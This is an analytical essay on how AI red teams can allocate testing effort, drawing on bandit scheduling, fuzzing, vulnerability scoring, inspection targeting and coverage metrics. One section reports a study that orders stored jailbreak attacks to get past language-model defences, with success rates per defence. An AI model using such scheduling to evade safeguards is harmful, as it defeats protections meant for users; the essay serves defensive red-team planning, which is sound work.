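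Thompson sampling instead explores more when the options' success rates are more uncertain. For each option, it keeps a Beta distribution, a curve over possible success rates. The curve's two parameters, α and β, act roughly as counts of successes and failures. Before each trial, the method draws one random number from each option's curve and picks the option with the highest draw. It then adds 1 to that option's α if the trial succeeds or to its β if the trial fails.

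Suppose two chatbots would cause equal losses, and a week of testing counts as a success if it finds a new serious flaw. Based on similar products, the team estimates success rates of 40 per cent for chatbot X and 20 per cent for chatbot Y. If it treats each estimate as worth five past trials and adds 1 to both parameters for caution, X starts with α = 5 × 0.4 + 1 = 3 and β = 5 × 0.6 + 1 = 4. Y starts with α = 2 and β = 5.

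The draws happen to be 0.31 for X and 0.38 for Y, so the team tests Y, although its average of 2/7, or 29 per cent, is lower than X's 43 per cent. The team finds nothing that week. Y's β rises to 6 and its average falls to 2/8, or 25 per cent. Y's chance of beating X in the next draw falls from 27 per cent to 22 per cent, so the team is less likely to pick Y next time but still might. If the chatbots' losses differed, the team would multiply each draw by that chatbot's loss before comparing them.

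This approach is hard for expert teams because they can run so few trials. With 120 one-week trials and 200 products, the team can't try each product once. Half-day trials would allow six per product, but an expert may need longer than that just to get started. Bandit methods therefore suit automated attacks, which can run thousands of trials. Experts could use them to choose among groups of products, such as all the agents built by one division, where each result is evidence about the whole group.

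### Scheduling 30 stored attacks

*Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) tests these ideas on language models. The experiment used a fixed library of 30 attacks and three models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Gemma-4-26B and GPT-5.2. For each harmful request, a scheduler ordered the attacks, and the tester tried them until one worked or five had failed. The researchers also ran GPT-5.2 behind three added defences, one at a time.

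They compared four ways of choosing the order. The first ranked the attacks by their past success rates on a separate set of 50 requests, and was the simplest. The second asked a language model, GPT-4o, to rank the attacks using those rates, the request and a short description of each attack. The third, Thompson sampling, started from the past rates, using the starting values in the chatbot example, and updated them after each request. The fourth combined past rates, GPT-4o's judgement and live feedback.

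When no defence had been added, the past rates were a very good guide to which attacks to try first. Ranking attacks by these rates led to success within five attempts on 99 per cent of requests for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 90 per cent for Gemma-4-26B and 77 per cent for GPT-5.2, compared with only 19 per cent for GPT-5.2 when the order was random.

The ranking became less reliable as the defences changed. The table gives the percentage of requests for which an attack on GPT-5.2 succeeded within five attempts.

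| Added defence | Past rates | Past rates and feedback | Past rates and GPT-4o | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 77.6 | 79 | 79.8 |
| Reconstructing the user's intent | 62 | 62.2 | 67 | 67 |
| Checking for consistent answers | 51 | 54.8 | 54 | 55 |
| Detecting harmful content | 19 | 25.4 | 28 | 34.6 |

The harmful-content detector changed the order of the attacks most. The top-ranked attack fell out of the top ten, and the seventh became the best. Feedback helped most against this defence, but it didn't restore the old success rate because the detector also made every attack harder. Against intent reconstruction, feedback barely changed the result after five attempts but more than doubled success on the first attempt, from 12 to 25.4 per cent.

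When the old ranking was still right, exploring reduced first-attempt success. Thompson sampling cut it from 92 to 86.2 per cent on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 59 to 49.8 per cent on Gemma-4-26B. Its results also depended on luck, since changing only the order of the requests moved its five-attempt success rate by 2 to 8 percentage points, depending on the model and defence. Good advice can also take a lot of computation. To rank the attacks on GPT-5.2, GPT-4o processed about 11,900 tokens (pieces of text) per request, more than three times as many as the attacks themselves used, although caching reduced the cost.

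For an expert team, this supports starting each year with last year's findings and replacing them when new results contradict them, especially after the filters change. The experiment gives no direct evidence about choosing among products, because each scheduler worked on one model and one defence at a time. It also counted every successful attack equally, regardless of how much harm the answer could have done.

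### Dividing machine time among programs

Fuzzing researchers have studied the choice among many targets more directly. *Scheduling Black-box Mutational Fuzzing* (Woo, 2013) compares 26 schedulers on 100 file-conversion programs, and on one video program with 100 different starting files. The researchers fuzzed each of the 200 combinations for ten days, using 48,000 hours of processor time in total, and logged every result. They could then replay the logs to see what any scheduler would have found.

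Standard bandit methods assume that a good option stays good. But a program has a finite number of bugs, so a scheduler that keeps returning to its best target eventually runs out of new ones to find. The method Woo recommends picks targets at random, favouring those with the most distinct bugs per unit of time, and gives each pick a fixed amount of time. On average, it found about 1.5 times as many distinct bugs as the scheduler in a leading fuzzing tool, which favoured targets with the most bugs per run. An expert team should likewise divide its findings by expert-weeks rather than by attempts, or products that are slow to test will look more productive than they are.

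Nikolić and Jain (2024), in *Fuzzing at Scale*, dealt with declining returns by giving recent results more weight. With a discount of 0.9 per turn, a result from ten turns ago counts for about a third as much as a new one. Their most advanced scheduler also made more of its choices at random as time passed, because past progress became a poorer guide. Compared with giving every program equal time, it covered 29 per cent more code in total across 1,000 Ubuntu programs, and 10 per cent more across 345 from OSS-Fuzz. Individual Ubuntu programs received between two minutes and nearly two and a half hours.

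A scheduler can raise total coverage while doing worse on many individual programs. On the Ubuntu programs, the simplest bandit scheduler covered 15 per cent more code overall than equal time did, but equal time did better on more programs, by a margin of 47 per cent of the set. The simple scheduler concentrated on a minority of programs that yielded a lot of code. The advanced one beat equal time on both measures, though its lead in individual programs was only 8 per cent. Nikolić and Jain ran each comparison once. They measured code coverage, so these figures don't show how much harm the extra testing would have prevented.

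### Shallow and repeated flaws

The main objection to following yield is that it rewards whatever is easiest to find. Nikolić and Jain acknowledge that finding bugs takes less effort when testing many programs briefly, because it is easier to find some bug among many programs than a deeply hidden one among a few. An expert team judged by its findings could spend a year collecting trivial failures, or reporting the same weakness in 50 chatbots.

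Suppose the team in the example portfolio used the same equal-value rule but counted every serious flaw as 1, regardless of loss. It would give about 90 of its 120 expert-weeks to class C and find about 17 flaws, compared with about nine under the weighted plan. But it would remove only about 152 units of expected loss, which is slightly less than the equal split removes and less than a third of what the weighted plan removes.

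Defenders of the fourth view reply that yield should account for severity and novelty, not just the number of findings. Severity is the *L* in the formula. For novelty, the team could give full credit for the first flaw of its kind and credit a repeat only for harm that nobody else would have prevented. Once an expert has turned an attack into a stored test, product teams can look for repeats themselves, so another week of expert time spent on repeats adds little.

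I find no fault with the reply in principle, but rating severity takes work.

Nikolić and Jain found 4,908 bugs in 675 Ubuntu programs in three-day runs with two fuzzers, but could not readily tell which an attacker could exploit. The maintainers of Ubuntu and Debian told them that no automatic method existed. At 15 minutes per bug, rating them all would take about 31 weeks of one expert's time, a quarter of the example team's year.

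Weighting also can't help with a severe flaw that takes weeks to reach. An expert who is combining several small weaknesses into one attack may have nothing to report until the last one is found, and a team that reassigns people after every week without findings would end the work just before it succeeded. Committing experts to a class A product for several weeks at a time would protect such work, though a more flexible schedule would have spent some of those weeks on other products.

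## Can dangerous products be identified before testing?

Committing experts to one product for several weeks makes sense only if the team has good reason to expect serious harm from it. A team that ranks products by harm must assume it can tell dangerous products from harmless ones using facts on a form, such as what data a product reads and what actions it can take. A team that ranks by yield needs more information, because it must estimate how likely each product is to have a flaw, how much loss the flaw would cause, and the rate at which testing would find it.

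A team can pick products to test at random without forecasting which ones are dangerous. Most of the products it picks will be harmless, so random sampling is worthwhile only if the team's forecasts are bad enough. Running light automated tests on every product doesn't require a forecast either. But if the team then sends experts to the products with the most alarms, it is assuming that alarms predict serious flaws.

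There is little public information about how well forecasts can identify dangerous AI products before testing. But researchers in software security, workplace safety, food hygiene and software engineering have compared their own forecasts with what happened later.

### Which software flaws attackers will exploit

Companies learn of far more security vulnerabilities than they can repair. Many rank them with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates severity from 0 to 10. A group at FIRST, an international association of security response teams, produces the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that somebody will try to exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) points out that EPSS does not estimate how much damage an attack would do, which a red team also needs to know about a product.

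*Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023) evaluates a ranking by two measures. Efficiency is the share of repaired vulnerabilities that attackers went on to exploit. If a company repairs 100 vulnerabilities and attackers exploit 60 of them, efficiency is 60 per cent. Coverage, as the paper defines it, is the share of exploited vulnerabilities that the company had repaired. If attackers exploit 100 vulnerabilities and the company had repaired 40 of them, coverage is 40 per cent. Because its denominator is based on observed attacks, this kind of coverage reveals something about the failures a ranking missed.

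Both measures count every case equally, which can mislead a red team. In the example portfolio, a top tier containing only class A has an efficiency of 50 per cent, because five of its ten products have a serious flaw. Its coverage is only 11 per cent, because it contains just five of the portfolio's 47 flawed products. But those five account for 500 of the 800 units of expected loss, so coverage weighted by harm is 62.5 per cent.

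To test the third version of EPSS, Jacobs and colleagues trained it on data up to the end of October 2022. The model used 1,477 facts about each vulnerability, such as its age, its vendor and whether anyone had published code to exploit it. The researchers then scored about 192,000 vulnerabilities as of December 1 and compared the scores with the attacks that sensors around the world recorded over the next 30 days.

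| Repair rule | Share of all vulnerabilities to repair | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS of 7 or more | 58.1% | 82.1% |
| EPSS of 0.088 or more | 7.3% | 82% |
| CVSS of 9.1 or more | about 15% | 33.5% |
| EPSS, same effort | about 15% | 90.4% |

EPSS required about an eighth as many repairs as CVSS for the same coverage. For the same number of repairs, its efficiency was 24.1 per cent, compared with 6.1 per cent for CVSS. The sensors record attempted attacks whether or not they succeed, mostly against systems exposed to the public internet, and miss any attack they aren't programmed to recognise.

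The model's developers have since reported similar reductions in effort. Empirical Security's *Introducing EPSS v4* reports that the fourth version matched the coverage of a CVSS cut-off of 7 by selecting 6 per cent of vulnerabilities instead of 50.7 per cent. The fifth version has been in use since June 15, 2026. It scored 0.633 and the fourth version scored 0.514 on the same data, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking would score 1.

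These tests are easier than the one a red team faces, because a new AI product has no history of attacks. Attackers targeted almost 8,000 vulnerabilities in December 2022 alone, compared with 12,243 over all six and a half years of data, so many of the 8,000 must have been under attack already.

Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, ran a harder test. They scored each new vulnerability as it stood 30 days after publication and removed any that the US government had already put on its list of known exploited vulnerabilities. They then took the top 5 per cent by each score and counted how many the government added to the list over the next 180 days.

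| Published | Later joined the list | In the top 5% by EPSS | In the top 5% by CVSS | Expected from a random 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 17 to December 31, 2025 | 40 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| January to March 2026 | 11 | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |

Both scores beat chance. EPSS did much better than the other score on the 40 vulnerabilities from 2025, but the 11 from early 2026 are too few to show which was better in that period. Even together, the two selections missed 21 of the 40 vulnerabilities in 2025 and six of the 11 in 2026, more than half each time. The government list is also incomplete, because officials add a vulnerability only when they learn of an attack.

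Coarse scores also left many vulnerabilities tied. In 2025, 1,678 of the 1,919 places in the CVSS selection went to vulnerabilities that scored exactly 9.8. Martinuz and Ceravolo broke ties by taking the oldest first, but choosing differently among the tied vulnerabilities could have caught anywhere from three to nine of the 40. A red team has the same problem when its top tier contains more products than it can test. If it tests them in order of registration, the registration date mostly determines which products get tested.

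The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, has adopted a simpler method. It used to try to analyse every vulnerability, adding details such as a severity score and the affected products. But submissions rose 263 per cent from 2020 to 2025, and staff could not keep up, even though they analysed nearly 42,000 vulnerabilities in 2025, 45 per cent more than in any earlier year. Since April 15, 2026, they have prioritised vulnerabilities that meet certain criteria (NIST, 2026). Securin's *Enrichment Was the Smaller Gap* (2026) lists the criteria as known exploitation, use of the software by the federal government, and whether the software is of a type that a presidential order defines as critical.

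These criteria form a trigger rule based on past attacks and on where people use the software, not on CVSS or EPSS scores. NIST acknowledges that they may miss some high-impact vulnerabilities, and lets anyone request an analysis by email. An AI team could easily do something similar by letting any employee ask to move a product up a tier, though this would help only with dangers that somebody had noticed.

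### Which workplaces inspectors should visit

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) and its state partners inspect less than 1 per cent of the workplaces they oversee. Each year from 1999 to 2014, one OSHA programme listed workplaces that had high injury rates two years earlier. If a local office could not inspect its whole list, software randomly chose which workplaces to inspect, so researchers could compare inspected workplaces with similar ones skipped by chance.

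*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) did this for the lists from 2001 to 2010. It found that an inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9 per cent reduction. It then estimated how many injuries OSHA would have prevented if it had made the same number of inspections but chosen the workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results.

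| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, relative to the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries in the past, averaged over four years | 1.9 times |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times |
| Largest reduction from an inspection, predicted by machine learning | 2.2 times |

Most of the gain came from using several years of injury data for each workplace instead of one, which needs no machine learning. A single year's injury rate depends heavily on luck, and a workplace that had one bad year may already have fixed the cause. An expert team could get a similar benefit by keeping several years of findings for each type of product, and could explain the ranking to a product team.

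Choosing the workplaces where an inspection would help most did only slightly better than choosing those with the most expected injuries (last two rows). If AI products are similar, a team with good estimates of harm loses little by ranking products by harm instead of by how much each week of testing would achieve.

The benefits were similar when Johnson and colleagues trained their models only on the lists from 2001 to 2006 and applied them to those from 2007 to 2010. But they calculated these benefits from past records, and OSHA did not try the new rules. The effect of an inspection is also uncertain. The researchers' prespecified analysis found a reduction of only 4 per cent, or 0.8 injuries per inspection, and narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.07), according to Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*. Arnold Ventures, which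 funded the work, calls that estimate conservative because inspectors later visited some of the comparison workplaces too.

The lists also left out most workplaces that reported few injuries. The Regulatory Review's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* (2013) argues that choosing by injury rate alone sends inspectors to many firms that follow the rules. This method also misses dangerous firms that report inaccurately or whose hazards have not yet seriously hurt anyone. According to Claims Journal (2025), OSHA's current programme can select workplaces that report rates well below their industry's average or fail to submit the form. A red team could likewise check an agent whose form lists no permissions.

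### When the records reflect the inspector

Chicago's health department inspects over 15,000 restaurants and other food businesses, most of them twice a year. In 2015 it introduced a model to decide which to visit first. The model estimates the chance that an inspector will find a critical violation, such as food kept at an unsafe temperature. The city trained it on 17,075 routine inspections from September 2011 to April 2014, then simulated a new order for 1,637 inspections from September and October 2014. In the simulation, inspectors reached businesses with critical violations 7.4 days earlier on average. They found 69 per cent of these businesses in the first half of the visits, compared with about 50 per cent if the order were random.

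In *Hindsight Analysis of the Chicago Food Inspection Forecasting Model*, Kannan, Shapiro and Bilgic (2019) found that the model's strongest predictor of a critical violation was who had inspected the business last time. The city had sorted its inspectors into six groups. Inspectors in one group had cited critical violations in 40.6 per cent of their inspections, compared with 2.4 per cent for another group. If someone from the first group had made the last visit, the model multiplied the odds of a critical violation by about 4.7, even if that inspector had found nothing wrong. A critical violation at the last visit multiplied the odds by only about 1.5.

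The simulated schedule put all 99 businesses last inspected by the first group among its first 234 visits. Inspectors cited 43 of the 99 for critical violations, about three times the usual rate. Those businesses may have been more dangerous, or the same strict inspectors may have gone back to them. The model would look accurate in either case, because the city checked it against inspectors' reports and had no separate measure of food safety.

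The seven-day gain is also uncertain because the simulation assumes that an inspector would have found the same violation on any day in the two months. But Kannan and colleagues found that food temperature violations were more common in warm weather. They also reported that both routine inspections and those prompted by complaints found more violations after the model was introduced. Complaint inspections should not have found more if the model had led inspectors to problems sooner. City staff said that changes made to the inspection programme after feedback from the state could explain the increase, so the model's real gain is unknown.

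Red-team records have the same weakness, and it is probably worse there because a small team has few testers and their skills vary widely. If the best tester spends two years on healthcare products, those products will produce the most findings, and a model trained on the findings will assign the best tester to them again. A team can reduce the problem by rotating testers between types of product and recording who tested what. It can then include the tester's identity in the model and score every product as if the same person had tested it.

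### Which files contain bugs

Software engineers have long tried, with some success, to predict which parts of a program contain bugs. In *Predicting the Location and Number of Faults in Large Software Systems*, Ostrand, Weyuker and Bell (2005) ranked the files in successive releases of a large inventory system by predicted number of faults, using features such as size, recent changes and past faults. On average, the top 20 per cent of files contained 83 per cent of the faults that testers and users later found.

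Ranking the files by size alone did nearly as well, with 73 per cent. Large files have more room for bugs but take longer to inspect, so inspecting the largest fifth takes much more than a fifth of the work. A red team that finds the most flaws in its largest products should check how many it finds per expert-week before concluding that those products are the best place to look.

*Does Bug Prediction Support Human Developers?* (Lewis, Lin and colleagues, 2013) reports a test at Google of whether such forecasts help the people who receive them. The company flagged files that had needed many recent bug fixes, so that developers would see the warning when reviewing changes to them. There was no identifiable change in the developers' behaviour. One likely reason is that the warning came with no suggested action. A label such as "top tier" has the same fault. A note that a product reads email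 from strangers and can send replies without approval is more useful, because it gives the tester a place to start.

### How consistently people classify AI systems

A tier assigned from a form can be wrong because someone misunderstood a question. In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026) asked employees of a company with over 100,000 staff to classify AI systems under the EU AI Act using an online questionnaire. Eleven did so while the researchers watched, and 67 worked alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions, and nine of them mentioned the one about whether other EU product laws require an outside assessment of the system.

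In the observed sessions, several employees answered the question on prohibited practices by imagining how someone might misuse the system. This often led to a wrong classification, because the Act's criterion is intended use. Red teams, however, need to imagine misuse. An organisation that takes its tiers directly from a legal questionnaire will train its staff to ignore the dangers that red teams look for.

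Schnitzer and colleagues did not measure how often two people would put the same system in the same tier. *Good Intentions, Risky Inventions*, a 2024 study, comes closer to measuring this. It had a language model classify 138 uses of AI on phones and wearable devices as unacceptable, high-risk or low-risk under the Act. Two of the researchers classified the same uses by hand and agreed with the model on 85 per cent of them, leaving about 21 in dispute.

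People with similar professional backgrounds can also read the Act differently. In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), four such people sorted 87 of the Act's requirements into three categories. Their overall agreement was 0.69, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but agreement between pairs ranged from 0.46 to 0.83. Because they sorted requirements rather than products, this is only indirect evidence of how consistently people would assign products to tiers.

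According to *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark* (2026), the Act describes prohibited and high-risk systems fairly explicitly, but a system near the line between limited and minimal risk can often be placed in either tier, depending on the wording of its description. For a red team, confusing these two lowest tiers matters less than placing a dangerous product in either of them.

Even perfect agreement about which tier a product belongs in would not show that the tiers predict harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act's tiers rest on an abstract assessment of risk by lawmakers and the European Commission. Agreeing that the email agent described earlier is outside the high-risk list, for example, would not make it safer.

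The direct test would compare the risk tier each product received before release with the flaws testers later found in it, or with its incidents. No organisation appears to have published such a comparison for AI products. The headline figures in Microsoft's latest transparency report include the number of reviews and red-team operations, but do not break down findings by risk level. Large companies probably have the data. Microsoft's security response centre alone processed over 11,000 submissions in 2025, though these cover much more than AI.

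A useful comparison would need equally thorough testing in each tier, because experts who test only the top tier can find flaws only there. A random sample of products in the low tiers would therefore need full tests. The comparison would also need a record of each product's original tier, because staff are likely to move a product to a higher tier after an incident.

### What a misplaced product costs

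Suppose again that five of the 150 class C products in the example portfolio are actually as risky as those in class A. If the team follows the best plan for the existing tiers, it still removes about 527 units of expected loss, but no expert examines the five products, which carry another 250 units. Had the team known about them, it would have spread its 120 weeks across 15 class A products and the 40 in class B, and removed about 661 units. The five misclassifications therefore reduce the expected loss removed by about 134 units, or 27 each.

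Placing products too high loses about half as much as placing them too low. If the team wrongly put five class C products in class A, it would spend nearly seven weeks on each of them and remove about 460 units instead of 527. In practice the loss would be smaller, since an expert would soon notice that a drafting aid can't do much damage and move on. But nobody would notice a dangerous product in class C, because nobody is testing that class. This is a good reason to place doubtful products higher, as long as class A stays small enough to test properly.

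To look for misplaced products, the team could spend 15 of its 120 weeks checking 60 randomly chosen class C products, at a quarter of a week each. This is slightly longer than the one-day checks described earlier. The team moves any class A product it finds to the right class, then divides the remaining 105 weeks so that the last hour spent on each tested product has equal value. The table assumes that every check is correct.

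| Class C products that belong in class A | Average number found by 60 checks | Expected loss removed with checks | Expected loss removed without checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 499 | 527 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 530 | 527 |
| 5 | 2 | 551 | 527 |
| 10 | 4 | 600 | 527 |

If no product is misplaced, the checks reduce the amount the team removes by about 28 units, or 5 per cent. They make up for this loss once about three products, or 2 per cent of class C, are misplaced.

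The break-even point hardly depends on how many checks the team makes. In the quarter of a week that a check takes, the team could remove about half a unit by working on classes A and B instead. Finding a misplaced product lets the team remove about 27 more units, so a check is worthwhile if it has at least about a 1.8 per cent chance of finding one. If the expert recognises only four in five misplaced products, the break-even point rises from about 2.7 such products to 3.3.

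Checking which class products belong in is worth the time only if it finds serious misplacements. Suppose the checks found that all 60 products belonged in class B. The team would remove about 510 units, still less than the 527 it would remove without checking, because an extra class B product is worth barely more than the testing time it needs. The 15 per cent disagreement over wearable and phone uses is well above the 2 per cent threshold, but this doesn't show that checking is worthwhile, because nobody knows in how many of those disputes a product with class A's risk would end up in class C.

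A team that has never checked its low tier should probably make the 60 checks once. It risks 28 units to find out whether it is overlooking a much larger loss. If three products are misplaced, it has a 79 per cent chance of finding at least one. If it finds none, the 95 per cent upper bound on the number of misplaced products is five, so further checks might still be worthwhile.

Finding one misclassified product can also lead to others. If all five products were in class C because the form never asked about permission to send email, an expert who found one could search the inventory for the rest. With all five in the right class and 105 weeks left, the team would remove about 624 units.

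The team could also aim some checks at suspicious products, as OSHA does with workplaces that report unusually low injury rates. If 30 products with incomplete or implausible forms included four of the five misplaced ones, checking those 30 would take 7.5 weeks and let the team remove about 619 units, compared with 541 from 30 random checks. But the team can't know in advance that its suspicions are that accurate. Keeping some checks random would show how many misplaced products have forms that look normal.

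## Do coverage figures show how many failures remain?

A team that distrusts its forecasts can run automated tests on every product and report the coverage. People who favour breadth tend to think high coverage means little risk remains, whereas critics think it shows only how much testing was done. In the example portfolio, splitting the expert-weeks equally covers all 200 products but leaves 641 of the 800 units of expected loss. The best plan covers 50 products and leaves 273 units.

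Product coverage is the crudest coverage measure. Software engineers have studied finer ones for decades, and their results tell us more about what we can learn from a coverage figure.

### Lines of code and planted faults

Nobody can count the bugs that tests have missed, so programmers often rely on code coverage instead. The simplest kind, statement coverage, is the share of a program's statements that the tests run. Tests can't find a bug in code they never run, so coverage must matter to some extent. But larger sets of tests usually have higher coverage and find more bugs, which makes it hard to tell whether coverage itself helps find bugs.

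To separate the two, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness* (Inozemtseva and Holmes, 2014) drew 31,000 random sets of tests from the developer-written tests for five large Java programs. Each set contained 3, 10, 30, 100, 300, 1,000 or 3,000 tests. A tool planted thousands of small faults in each program, such as a changed constant or a deleted function call, and the researchers measured the share that each set caught.

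Among test sets of all sizes, those with higher coverage tended to catch more faults. The rank correlations were between 0.79 and 0.95, where 1 means that coverage and faults caught put the sets in the same order. Among sets of equal size, the correlation was always lower. For one program it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on the size of the sets and the kind of coverage, and for another from at least 0.80 to about zero. Stricter kinds of coverage, such as those that require tests to try every combination of conditions in a decision, were hardly more informative.

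The study has a weakness that matters for red teams. If the developers' full set of tests missed a planted fault, the researchers assumed the change was harmless and left it out. They excluded up to 35 per cent of a program's planted faults this way, possibly including some of the hardest to find.

Gopinath and colleagues reached a conclusion more favourable to coverage in *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014). They compared 250 Java projects, using each project's whole set of tests, because developers usually want to judge the one set they have. Statement coverage strongly predicted the share of planted faults that a project's tests caught, and taking the number of tests into account did not improve the prediction.

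Gopinath and Holmes later worked together on the disagreement in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size* (Chen et al., 2020), which argues that holding test set size fixed is misleading. Developers write each test to exercise something new rather than choosing tests at random. Coverage and size therefore rise together, and holding one fixed weakens the apparent effect of the other.

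They also point out a statistical problem with studies that test whether a set of tests finds one particular fault. In one case, 23 of 6,068 tests could find the fault, so a random tenth of the tests found it 91 per cent of the time. Because so few sets missed the fault, even a perfect predictor could reach a correlation of only about 0.56. This affects Inozemtseva and Holmes less, since they measured the share of thousands of faults that each set caught.

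In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used 231 real faults. They built test sets by adding a test only if it increased coverage, and compared them with random sets of the same size. The sets built for coverage were more likely to find the fault, but covering all the code did not guarantee finding it. When the researchers cut sets that had found a fault down to just enough tests for full coverage, the smaller sets were substantially less likely to find it.

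Coverage can therefore be a good guide to which test to add next, even though it doesn't show how many faults the finished set of tests has missed. Once coverage is complete, it no longer helps with that choice. Chen and colleagues got the best results by first choosing tests that increased coverage, then choosing tests that caught more planted faults.

### Neuron coverage

A neural network's behaviour depends mostly on numbers it has learned, so running every line of its code shows little. *DeepXplore* (2017) proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold during testing. The result depends heavily on the threshold. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67 to 17 per cent when the threshold rises from 0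 to 0.75.

Harel-Canada and colleagues tested whether raising neuron coverage produces better tests. They used eight networks that recognised digits, recognised objects or steered a car. They also used two algorithms that alter images slightly to make a network err. They added a reward for activating more neurons, varied its strength, and generated 2,095 sets of altered images. For each combination of network, algorithm and threshold, they calculated the correlation between neuron coverage and the share of images that caused an error.

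Only two of the 64 results showed a strong positive correlation, while 33 were negative. The method probably explains part of this, because an algorithm that also has to activate neurons is less able to cause errors. As the researchers strengthened the reward, the average attack success rate fell from 65 to 35 per cent. The experiment is good evidence against making neuron coverage a goal, which Harel-Canada and colleagues warn against. It is weaker evidence about what coverage shows when nobody is trying to raise it.

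Neuron coverage can also reach its maximum before testers have found all the failures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs activated nearly all the neurons, and reports that unusual failures remained undiscovered after coverage reached 100 per cent.

Researchers have since proposed more elaborate measures, but these can also have problems. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) examines one that uses the variance of neurons' outputs. If two tests give a neuron outputs of +10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding two tests with outputs of +5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5, so the score falls even though the tester has run more tests. The measure also has no maximum, so testers can't use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues add that a test set made up entirely of unusual inputs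 may find many faults and still have low coverage.

These measures are harder to apply to language models. According to *RACC* (2026), the older ones require too much computation for models this large, and very few studies have developed measures specifically for language models. *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024) found that a classifier could use neuron activity to distinguish ordinary requests from attempts to bypass safeguards with 93.6 per cent accuracy. This could help a product detect attacks, but it doesn't show how many attacks would still work. An expert team often can't observe neuron activity because the product uses another company's model.

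### Dividing inputs into classes

Most AI coverage figures count categories, such as types of harm or attack, on the assumption that trying a few examples from each is better than trying examples at random. Software engineers call this approach partition testing and have argued about it since the 1970s.

*Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) reports that Duran and Ntafos ran simulations in 1984 after two well-known books had given opposite advice. With the same number of tests, partition testing was only slightly better than random testing. Duran and Ntafos concluded that random testing would probably take less effort per fault found if defining the classes took much work.

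Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, varied the assumptions and got similar results. One test is enough for a class whose inputs all work or all fail. But real classes usually contain both kinds, so a success on one input is little evidence about the others. Partition testing did better when testers defined narrow classes around failures they had reason to expect.

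Comparing two probabilities shows when dividing the inputs helps. If a fraction θ of all inputs cause a failure, *n* random tests find at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ. If a tester instead divides the inputs into two classes with failure rates θ₁ and θ₂, and runs *j* tests in the first and *k* in the second, the probability is 1 − (1 − θ₁)ʲ(1 − θ₂)ᵏ.

*Analyzing partition testing strategies* (Weyuker and Jeng, 1991) found that partition testing is at least as likely as random testing to find a failure if the classes are equal in size and get equal numbers of tests. *On the relationship between partition and random testing* (Chen and Yu, 1994) extended this to classes of different sizes, provided that each gets tests in proportion to its size. This holds because, with *n* tests in total, the probability that proportional testing misses every failure is the *n*th power of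 the weighted geometric mean of the classes' pass rates. For random testing, it is the *n*th power of the weighted arithmetic mean, which is never smaller.

Suppose an email assistant could receive 1,000 different messages, 900 without attachments and 100 with them. Forty-five of these messages, all in the same class, make the assistant leak data. The tester can run 20 tests and doesn't know which class contains the failures. The table gives the chance of finding at least one failure.

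| How the tester spreads 20 tests | All failures among the 900 without attachments | All failures among the 100 with attachments |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| In proportion: 18 without, 2 with | 60.3% | 69.8% |
| Equally: 10 without, 10 with | 40.1% | 99.7% |

The equal spread is much worse than random testing if the failures are in the large class, and much better if they are in the small one. But the proportional and equal spreads both cover 100 per cent of the classes, wherever the failures are.

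A scanner that makes ten attempts in every cell of a grid spreads its tests equally. This can be a good way to find failures, since attackers look for unusual inputs and a small cell may contain many successful attacks. A team can't follow Chen and Yu's rule exactly, because nobody knows how many inputs a cell such as "hidden instructions in a PDF" contains. The team could use the product's real traffic as a rough guide to size, but it would then run few tests on the rare inputs that attackers prefer. The rule also counts every failure equally, regardless of harm.

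### Whether varied attacks predict later failures

AI researchers often treat a varied set of attacks as a representative one. *Black-Box Red Teaming of Agentic AI* (2026) uses 120 scenarios in each area of risk, with each type of attack making up 15 to 25 per cent of them. It also requires the average similarity between pairs of scenarios to stay below 0.7, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The paper presents these figures as confirming that the scenarios are diverse and realistic. They support the claim of diversity but not the claim of realism, because none of them compares a scenario with a real attack. Average similarity also has a fault that Kim and colleagues found in the variance measure. Adding a near-copy of an existing scenario can make the set look less varied, although the set still contains every earlier test.

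Other coverage scores count successful attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) counts how many of six threat categories its attacks trigger. A score of two out of six could mean the product is fairly safe or the attacker is weak. The paper sensibly reports the score alongside other measures, including how severe the flaws are and how often they recur in repeated trials.

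Some evidence suggests that training a model's defences on varied attacks helps. *AutoPI* (2026) cites work in which models resisted unfamiliar attacks better when the same number of training examples covered more attack skills. Another study it cites found that such training protects least against attacks unlike those in the training set. This supports giving developers varied findings to train on, but a coverage score still doesn't show how many failures remain. Each study also measured variety using its own list of attacks, so their scores may not be comparable.

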